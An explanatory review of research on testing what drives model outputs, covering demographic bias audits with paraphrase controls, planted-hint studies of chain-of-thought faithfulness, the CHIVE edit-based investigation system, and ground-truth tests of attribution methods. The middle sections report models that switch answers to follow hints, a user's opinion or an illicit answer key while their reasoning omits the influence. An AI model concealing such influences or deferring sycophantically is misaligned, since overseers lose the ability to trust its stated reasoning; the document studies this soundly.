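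To check that the method can find an effect, they asked the models "Is this patient male?" after a gender swap. The swap flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than the paraphrases did. The method can therefore find very large effects, but with 100 patients it could easily miss small ones. For example, if there were ten patients for whom only the swap or only the paraphrase flipped the answer, the swap would have to account for nine or ten of those flips to pass the threshold. The divergences are more sensitive, and they showed no effect of gender either.

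Running the same prompt several times is a weaker control than paraphrasing, because it measures only the randomness in how a model picks its words. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than this randomness did. Two of the 14 were gender swaps on the larger model. For 12 of the 14, including both gender swaps, no measure showed an effect larger than that of paraphrasing. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the choice of control may not be the only reason their results differ.

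### Pain medication and race

A similar reanalysis covers *Q-Pain* (2021), a set of pain-management cases with blanks for the patient's race and gender. In one case, ibuprofen hasn't helped a 52-year-old with back and leg pain, and the model is asked whether to offer hydrocodone, an opioid. The original study found that GPT-2, an early language model, was more likely to refuse pain medication to some groups, especially Asian men.

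Yang and colleagues repeated the study with the same model. They compared all 28 pairs of eight groups and found significant differences in 5, compared with 7 in the original study. They then paraphrased the cases, which significantly changed the probability of refusal in 18 of 28 comparisons. Four of the 5 significant pairs had a matching significant paraphrase effect. They take this as a sign that the apparent racial bias may largely be sensitivity to wording.

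This is weaker evidence than the MedQA comparison. Two effects can both differ significantly from zero while one is much larger than the other, so the difference between them needs its own test. They ran such a test for Black and white men and for Asian and white men, and found no bias against the Black or Asian patients beyond the paraphrase effect, but neither pair was among the 5 with significant differences. The pair with the strongest evidence of a difference, Hispanic and Asian men, was also the one without a matching paraphrase effect under the strict threshold.

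The result for GPT-2 matters little for current systems. Two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, showed no significant bias against Black or Asian men. Yang and colleagues also cite *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (2024), which tested eight models newer than GPT-2 on these cases and found no significant overall bias.

### A gender bias that survives the control

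Bias-in-Bios is a collection of professional biographies. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each job, and asked the two Qwen3 models which job each person had. They recorded the log odds of "professor", which are positive if the model gives "professor" a higher probability than "nurse" and negative if it gives it a lower one.

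Here they had a direction to test, since texts often associate men with higher-status jobs. Let dᵢ be +1 if the edit turned biography i into a woman's and −1 if it turned it into a man's. They fitted

Δᵢ = β · dᵢ + error,

where Δᵢ is the log odds for the swapped biography minus the log odds for its paraphrase. The estimate of β is the average of dᵢ · Δᵢ. Random changes in both directions tend to cancel out, and so does any shift that every swap causes, whichever gender it produces.

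For Qwen3-32B, β was −0.485, far too large to be chance. Making the person a woman multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. Yet the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did, because the models gave one answer nearly all the probability for most biographies. Lowering the log odds by about half a point has no noticeable effect if they start at 15, but if they start at 0.2, it lowers the probability of "professor" from 0.55 to 0.43 and changes the answer. A bias of this size could therefore change many more answers in a task with many borderline cases.

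The result also exposes a weakness in the tests that ignore direction. Yang and colleagues reran DiscrimEval, a set of scenarios in which a model gives a yes-or-no recommendation about a person. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 over 70 scenarios. None of the 14 changes of race, gender or age they tried had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, and they conclude that the demographic effects are indistinguishable from those of paraphrasing.

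But these tests compared only the size of the changes. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log odds by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half, while a change of race raises them by 1 every time. Both edits move the outputs equally far, but only the change of race favours a group. Ruling out such a preference would require comparing the average signed changes, which the paper doesn't give for the paraphrases. The MedQA and MedPerturb tests share this limitation, so a gender swap that flips no more answers than a paraphrase could still shift the answers in a consistent direction.

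### Other controls, and the case against wording

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing a medical case can change its meaning, for example by making the patient seem less reliable. A "fairly intense" ache may sound slightly worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a good doctor might respond to that. Some of the flips from paraphrasing would then be reasonable, and the baseline for judging the gender swap would be too high. Yang and colleagues also tried a different control, adding the irrelevant sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" to the start of each MedPerturb case. Compared with this control, the gender edits still had no significant effect, but style edits often did, probably because they changed far more words than the extra sentence.

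*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, includes a control that resembles the real edit more closely. The main test changes a patient's gender and first name. The control changes only the name, replacing it with another from the same gender and racial group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". The audit also changes the gender while keeping the name, and runs 500 cases twice without any change.

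Sensitivity to wording is arguably also a serious fault in itself, because a patient's diagnosis could depend on how a question is phrased. The paraphrases changed 130 of the smaller model's 919 diagnoses. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a single irrelevant word, such as "banana", to the end of 900 questions. Accuracy fell in all seven models they tested, and the drop was significant in six. It fell from 64.7% to 60.3% for GPT-5-nano and from 59.1% to 45.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. However, the models had to answer with a single token. When they could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

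Sensitivity to wording can also be unfair, because people write differently. Gourabathina and colleagues chose their style edits partly because research links those writing styles to underrepresented patients. If one group hedges more than another and hedging changes the advice, the groups will get different advice even if gender and race themselves have no effect on the model's output.

So the 14.9% is a problem whatever a control shows, but a control helps identify the cause, which affects the remedy. If a model's answers are generally unstable, running several phrasings of each question and taking the majority answer might help. This may not work if the model consistently treats women differently, because its answers to every phrasing may have the same bias.

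### Names on résumés

Name swaps are also a common way to test hiring decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took 111 real résumés from information technology and changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. They then asked language models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the results are averages over the four.

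With a simple prompt, the interview rates of Black and white applicants differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models. Adding a real company's name, locations and description of its culture produced much larger gaps, as did telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. With a description of Meta and yes-or-no answers, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

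A ceiling effect may explain part of the change, but not all of it. With the simple prompt, Mistral Small accepted 87% of applicants, which left little room for a gap. With the realistic prompt, it accepted 40%. A shift in log odds that produces a 2-point gap near 87% produces a gap of about 4 points near 40%, but Mistral's gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

Karvonen and Marks report no paraphrase control and no swaps between names from the same group. But they measured a gap with a direction, which protects against some of the problem. Their significance test, McNemar's, looks only at résumés that get different decisions under the two names. If b of these favour the Black applicant and c the white one, a common form of the test statistic is

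(b − c)² / (b + c).

Suppose 20 of the 111 résumés get different decisions, a flip rate of 18%. If they split 10 to 10, the gap and the statistic are both 0, as expected from a model that is merely unstable. If they split 16 to 4, the gap is 10.8 points and the statistic is 7.2, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

General instability is therefore an unlikely explanation for gaps that all point the same way, but the particular names could still have had an effect of their own. A further experiment makes this less likely. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, and the models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Colleges differ in prestige as well as racial makeup, so this edit also changes several things at once, but not the same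 set of things as changing a name.

More recent audits use many names so that no single name can dominate the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and treats them as signals of a group rather than facts about a person. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) pairs one Black and one white applicant four times for each of 6,006 real job postings, for a total of 24,024 pairs. Using several names per group also lets an examiner measure how much decisions vary between names when race and gender stay the same.

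## Language models asked what changed their answer

An examiner who wants to know why a language model rejected a job applicant can ask the model. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers would like to read it to catch a model that cheats or follows bad advice. That only works if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports what influenced the answer. An examiner can check this by changing the supposed cause and running the model again.

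### Planting a hint

In a planted-hint experiment, the examiner supplies the influence:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours another option, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changes to B.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. The share of kept cases where it does is the disclosure rate.

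Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their cues included the opinions of supposed experts and patterns in the position of the right answer. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, tested newer models with six kinds of hint on two sets of exam-style questions, MMLU and GPQA. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off.

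Young ran the same kinds of hint, in more explicit wording, on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six, for a total of 41,832 runs. Two automated judges assessed disclosure for the five hints that consist of text:

| Source of the hinted answer | Answers changed to match | Disclosed, first judge | Disclosed, second judge |
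|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The first judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second counted any matching keyword, such as "professor said", as disclosure and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. If the reasoning mentions the professor but then argues for B on other grounds, the second judge counts a disclosure and the first may not. The professor's opinion is the most disclosed hint according to one judge and the second least disclosed according to the other. Young concludes that models disclose social pressure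 less often than rule-breaking, but that depends heavily on the choice of judge.

According to the first judge, disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its 39% the year before. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure. Disclosure rates therefore can't be compared between studies that use different wording or judges.

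The sixth hint moved the target answer to the top of the list without recommending it. Only 186 of 5,976 answers (3%) changed to the target, which is a rough estimate of how often answers change to it without a recommendation. The "earlier answer" hint changed 11% of answers. If 3 of those 11 percentage points would have occurred anyway, the hint didn't cause more than a quarter of the changes, and in those cases there was no influence to disclose. If none of those cases mentioned the hint, the disclosure rate for the rest would be about 50%, not 35.5%. A control edit, like the paraphrases used with the gender swaps, would directly measure how often answers change anyway.

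Young also searched for keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final response. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one answer, and a response that is little more than a letter has no room to mention a professor. Either way, someone who sees only the final response will miss most of the disclosures.

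### What a missing mention shows

A chain of thought is a short summary of an enormous computation, so it has to leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that planted-hint tests wrongly count this incompleteness as unfaithfulness. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, whose reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer.

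They then drew 128 samples for each question instead of one. If n of the samples give the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen samples mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. For the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16 in one model, but stayed below 0.5 in the other two. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, it hardly rose at all. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the reasoning was often merely incomplete.

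But the chance of at least one mention rises with k whenever mentions are possible. If every sample independently mentions the professor 13% of the time, the chance for 16 samples is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Someone who reads a single chain of thought will still find no mention 87% of the time. The result shows that the model can mention the professor in its reasoning, which matters to anyone training it to do so, but it doesn't make the other samples more informative.

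Zaman and Srivastava also applied two tests that don't look for the hint. The first replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the chains that had failed the hint test, and in one setting for 60%. The second trains the model to forget individual reasoning steps. For one model, at least half of the chains this test could assess contained a step that mattered.

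These tests show that the answer depended on the reasoning, but not that the reasoning mentioned what had influenced it. The professor's opinion could lead a model to write arguments for B, and those arguments could then lead it to answer B. Zaman and Srivastava find that part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint. So the reasoning isn't always a justification added after the model has settled on an answer. But someone who reads only the arguments would wrongly expect the model to choose B even without the professor's opinion.

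A model's mention of a hint is also ambiguous, since the model can cite a professor's opinion that didn't affect its answer. The planted-hint test can't detect this because it discards every case where the answer stayed the same.

### Predicting the answer to another question

Counterfactual simulatability is a stricter standard that covers both errors. An explanation passes if it helps someone predict what the model would do with a different input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen et al., 2023) applied this standard to language models.

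Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to write reasoning that shows how a cue in the input affected their answer. They run a model with and without the cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer from the run with the cue, then predicts the answer without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to make the cue's influence explicit. Training then makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

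In one example, someone asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model answered "no" but didn't give this opinion as a reason. After training, it argued that the act was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no". The training tries only to make the model's deference to people visible, not to prevent it.

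Accuracy would be a poor measure of success here. If a cue changes 35% of answers, a simulator that always predicts "no change" is right 65% of the time without detecting any influence. Hase and Potts therefore use the geometric mean

G = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised),

which is 0 for that simulator. Training raised G by 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU questions. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, detection rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

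They also tried more general changes, such as asking the same question about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". For these changes, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points. General questions are probably harder, which is how both studies that report this contrast interpret it, but the two gains use different measures. Hase and Potts also selected general questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed, which made the model's answers harder to predict.

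Even so, the reasoning improved very little on general questions. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from answers that had become easier to predict without reading the reasoning. On the other two, the advantage from reading it grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3. Neither training on cues nor training on general questions carried over to the other. Training also helped much less with cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. For these, G rose from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option.

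### Explaining random text

An examiner can see directly whether a multiple-choice answer changed, but a story or news article comes out differently on every run, so the examiner needs to measure how often the text has some property, or how strongly it has that property on average. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) search for small edits to the prompt that move such a measurement past a chosen threshold.

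In one example, GPT-2 responded 100 times to the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". The stories' average sentiment was below zero, though some stories were positive. Without "horrible", the average was above zero. With a threshold of zero, the word therefore counts as an explanation, but a stricter threshold might have given a different explanation or none.

The search masks one word at a time with underscores, generates several new texts and scores them with a separate classifier. Any word whose masking takes the score past the threshold is an explanation by itself. The search then tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, and skips any that contain an explanation it has already found. Testing combinations finds interchangeable causes, which deleting one passage at a time would miss.

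When each edit is run only a few times, some explanations will be due to chance. In one test, Goethals and colleagues used 10 runs and looked for words whose removal left fewer than 5 right-leaning articles. Suppose the true rate of right-leaning articles for a ten-word headline is 60% and removing a word never changes it. Each word would still meet the criterion about 17% of the time, and at least one of the ten would meet it about 84% of the time, assuming the tests are independent.

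Given a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, a small model called OLMo produced right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs. Replacing "Trump" with an underscore reduced this to 0, but replacing "to" reduced it to 1. The second drop is also too large to attribute to chance, though "to" has no obvious political content. The underscore may have changed the output by making the headline look odd, as a grey square covering part of a photograph can.

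Goethals and colleagues included a control in a test on story prompts. Paraphrasing the sentences that their method had identified reduced the average negative-sentiment score from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of random sentences reduced it to 0.31, so nearly three quarters of the improvement didn't depend on the method's choice of sentences.

### Finding causes that nobody planted

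Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, look for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and test its causes by editing the prompt. (Karvonen and Marks, who ran the résumé audit, are both among them.) Their system is called CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, and has four steps:

1. **Sample.** Run the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
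2. **Screen.** Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. For each one, it edits the prompt, collects a new batch of responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

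A user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function takes a random fraction from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies it by the first parameter, rounds down and adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

The agent suspected that the parameter names were misleading, since "max" isn't actually the maximum. Renaming the parameters to a and b reduced the errors to 1 in 30. It also tried other edits:

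| Edit | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% |

The two names interact, as the inputs to the AND network did. The error rate is 87% with both names kept, 17% or 7% with only one kept, and 3% with neither, so the interaction is 87 − 17 − 7 + 3 = 66 percentage points. Removing the surrounding code was a much larger edit than renaming two parameters, but it barely changed the error rate, so general sensitivity to edits can't explain the result.

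The agent's written explanation is less reliable than these measurements. It lists as refuted the hypothesis that Gemma was avoiding pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful. But asking for bugs halved the error rate, so the experiment doesn't rule this out as a contributing cause. Karvonen and colleagues expect many explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and don't treat them as ground truth. The judge's approval adds little assurance because the judge is the same model that ran the investigation.

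They evaluate other methods with claims that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out the rest. With 30 responses per batch, the difference between two rates near one half has a standard error of about 13 points, so sampling noise alone is very unlikely to produce a measured change of 50 points but could produce one of 15.

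Three filters then remove claims with a vague mechanism, edits that don't reproduce the result, and edits that change several things at once. For Gemma, these filters and a step to balance true and false claims cut the set from 4,433 to 1,294. The remaining claims are cleaner than those language models make in general, though the main results were similar without the filters.

CHIVE can also check a chain of thought without planting anything. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in 30 of 30 responses when the show was at the top of the list, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. It chose the show in only 4 responses when it was at the end. Popularity can't be the whole reason for the choice, because the show was equally popular in both positions.

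### Tools that read the network's internals

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools for interpreting activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into features with short labels. For each claim, a predictor model read the conversation and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of the tools up to five times.

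The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for Gemma:

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
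| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors. More tool calls, better instructions, and switching to a second model under study didn't change this.

The predictors did use the tools' output, but it misled them about as often as it helped. In one conversation about the streaming site Twitch, Gemma requested information about a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared only as a default setting for an unrelated function, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and reading them lowered the predictor's estimate that this change would matter from 0.56 to 0.32.

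The tools' descriptions usually included both the part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder explicitly identified one as the cause of the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. These tools had worked well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a secret. A secret can appear in the activations as a concept absent from the conversation, whereas CHIVE's causes are already in the prompt.

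The negative result is also limited in scope because CHIVE can only find causes that an edit to the prompt can remove, and a predictor can read the whole prompt without any tool. Most of the behaviours are also simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Anthropic uses such tools for harder questions, such as whether a model knew it was hiding misconduct, which no simple edit can answer. Karvonen and colleagues still don't find the result encouraging for harder cases, and they recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive evidence.

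### Training a model to predict its own changes

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own conversations and a claim about an edit, then trained it to answer "yes" or "no". They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. These examples were noisier than the evaluation claims because each rate came from 10 responses instead of 30.

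They then tested both models on planted hints, which were not part of the training. The question was whether removing the hint would change the answer. In half the cases it would, and in the other half the model would have given the same answer anyway. The table shows how often each model correctly said "yes", followed by how often it said "yes" when the hint had made no difference:

| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 as an outside reader |
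|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, hints on exam questions | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hints on exam questions | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Training improved all four results, a broader kind of transfer than Hase and Potts found. But the larger model still missed 89% of the cases where a user's opinion had changed its answer. Its probabilities separated these cases from the others better than its answers did, because it rarely said "yes" even when it should have.

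Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results. On held-out conversations, the explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones with specific predictions that were often wrong. When asked why it had agreed with a user, the trained Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 82% of those where it hadn't. A planted-hint test covers only the first group, so it would count this as 84% disclosure, even though the explanations barely distinguish the answers the opinion changed from those it didn't.

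Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does, as it might because it has access to its own internal state. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen, and then both on the same data about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. In a study of self-explanation, Li and colleagues had found such an advantage with the same two models in a planted-hint setting. Karvonen and colleagues don't know why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or it may appear only after a model has seen enough examples to learn the ordinary patterns in its behaviour.

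## Attribution methods tested on planted answers

Karvonen and colleagues measured which edits changed a model's behaviour, then used the measurements to grade tools that are meant to explain it. Researchers can grade an attribution method in a similar way, by running it on a network where they already know which inputs matter:

1. Build a dataset, or a network, in which a few chosen inputs determine the output.
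2. Apply the attribution method to the network.
3. Measure how much of the attribution goes to the chosen inputs, or how well the method ranks them.

Planted answers are much cheaper than laboratory measurements of mutations, but a network trained on data with a planted rule may not learn that rule. Suppose simulated applicants repay their loans exactly when they have a high income, and home ownership matches high income in 98% of cases. A network that uses only home ownership predicts repayment correctly 98% of the time. Because the planted answer is income, the test would reject an attribution method that correctly credits home ownership and accept a faulty one that credits income.

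Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the truth about how the data arose from the truth about what the model uses. An attribution method should be judged on whether it identifies what the model uses, even if the model relies on the wrong things.

### Simulated data for ecologists' networks

Olden and colleagues repeated Gevrey and colleagues' trout comparison on simulated data with known numerical relationships, so they could check each method's ranking of the inputs against the true ranking.

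The most accurate method needed no test inputs, because it reads the network's weights. In a network with one layer of hidden units between input and output, let w_ih be the weight from input i to hidden unit h, and v_h the weight from h to the output. The connection-weight score of input i is

Σ_h w_ih · v_h.

Its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods, which included perturbing the inputs. It was the only method that consistently ranked every input correctly. The others identified only the first few important inputs, or none. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, did worst.

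Garson's algorithm uses the sizes of the weights but not their signs. Suppose an input to a linear network has weights of 3 and −3 into two hidden units, and both units have a weight of 1 to the output. The two paths cancel, so the input has no effect on the output through them. The connection-weight method correctly scores the input 3 − 3 = 0, but Garson's algorithm counts two strong connections.

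The networks had probably learned most of the planted ranking, since one method could recover it from their weights. Poor training therefore can't fully explain the other methods' low scores. But the connection-weight method can fail when a network is far from linear. If the two hidden units in the example are ReLUs, the output is ReLU(3x) + ReLU(−3x) = 3|x|. The output then depends strongly on x, but the method still gives x a score of 0.

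Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, later tested a perturbation method that randomises each input in turn and measures how much the network's predictive ability falls. On simulated data with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships, the method ranked the inputs correctly every time and did at least as well as connection weights. It also works for any architecture. Kemp and colleagues were testing their own method, but their result is a good reason not to take Olden's comparison as evidence against perturbation in general.

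### Forcing a network to use a watermark

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, made sure that their networks used the planted signal by making everything else useless. They used photographs of birds:

1. Take two species that are easy to confuse and give every photograph a new label, positive or negative, at random.
2. Alter part of each positive photograph by blurring it, changing its brightness, shifting its hue, or adding noise or a watermark.
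3. Train a network to predict the new labels. Without using the alteration, it can expect to be right only half the time.
4. If its accuracy is above 95%, measure the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls inside the altered region.

Seventy of the 100 networks passed the accuracy threshold. The chance of getting 95% of 200 test photographs right by guessing is below 1 in 10⁴³, so these networks must have learned to detect the alteration.

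The five methods tested were slopes, SmoothGrad (slopes averaged over noisy copies of the picture), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. None consistently put nearly all the attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the picture. A random map would put 40% there. For most methods and alterations, the share inside the region barely rose during training, even as the networks' accuracy improved.

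The methods often found a watermark more easily than its absence. A network may classify a photograph as negative because the usual spot has no watermark, and a correct map would then highlight the empty spot. Zhou and colleagues count this spot as part of the right answer. They criticise earlier tests for leaving it out, including the one Yang (2019) proposed in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*.

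Zhou and colleagues also found that the networks in an earlier test might not have used the planted signal. The test's creators had put dogs and birds on different backgrounds and assumed that a network would rely on the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could classify the pictures from the animal alone or from the background alone, so a map that highlighted the animal could have been correct.

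Their standard may be too strict for some alterations. A network might detect a change in brightness by comparing the region with the rest of the picture. The pixels outside the region would then affect the output, even though they contain no information about the label by themselves. This objection is weaker for watermarks, which a network can recognise without using the rest of the picture.

For text, they gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used these articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of its attention weight, compared with their 7.9% share of the words. Their average share of the attention weight over eleven training runs was 10.3%.

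Rationale models, which select some words and classify the text from those alone, did much better. Nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version of the test, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half were random. The models often selected the random articles too, which would mislead a reader about which words the classifier needed.

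Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before relying on an attribution method. The examiner trains a similar network that has to use a known feature, then checks whether the method finds that feature.

### Looking for a fault nobody has mentioned

Unlike the examiner in those tests, a developer checking a new network usually doesn't know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

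To check whether each network had learned the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured the share that moved to the class paired with the signal. They counted a network as faulty if this share was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They compared attribution maps with a similarity index that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for hand X-rays and the hospital tag:

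| Maps compared | Slopes | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged X-rays, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged X-rays, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal networks on untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

(Guided backprop is a version of the slope that discards negative values on its way back through the network.)

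The maps show the tag fairly well when the network uses it and the examiner supplies a tagged X-ray. But they show it only somewhat less clearly when the network doesn't use it, so a developer could easily conclude that the network relies on the tag when it doesn't. None of the methods reliably revealed a network's dependence on background blur.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the untagged X-rays that the maps give no warning of an unknown signal. The similarity scores make this hard to judge, because 0.35 to 0.39 is only weak similarity by their rule of thumb. Two normal networks might also produce maps that differ this much, but the table doesn't compare two normal networks. Even a real difference would be of little use to a developer without a normal network for comparison.

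They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty network was 4. Each of three kinds of explanation lowered it to 3 among people who had not been warned about spurious signals. The only group with a median below 3 had been warned and saw how strongly the network responded to named concepts; its median was 2.

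The explanations had some effect, but not enough to make people reject a faulty network. Part of the effect may have been doubt about networks in general, since explanations that ranked influential training images also lowered the rating of a normal network from 4 to 3.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that works for all types of explanation and concludes, more hopefully, that some may help to detect unknown signals. For text, Sarpong and Commey describe a related protocol in which researchers plant words that give away the label, check that the network uses them, and see whether an attribution method ranks them near the top.

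### Networks built by hand

Another way to make sure that a network uses the planted rule is to set its weights by hand. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, build small networks that each compute one known rule, and test attribution methods on them much as programmers test single functions. Their networks include:

- **Interactions.** For example, salary may matter more to the credit score of an older client than a younger one.
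- **Irrelevant inputs.** Some inputs add the same amount to every class score. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these inputs should get no attribution.
- **Meaningful zeros.** A heart rate of 0 is decisive for a diagnosis, but a method that multiplies each slope by the input value gives it an attribution of 0.

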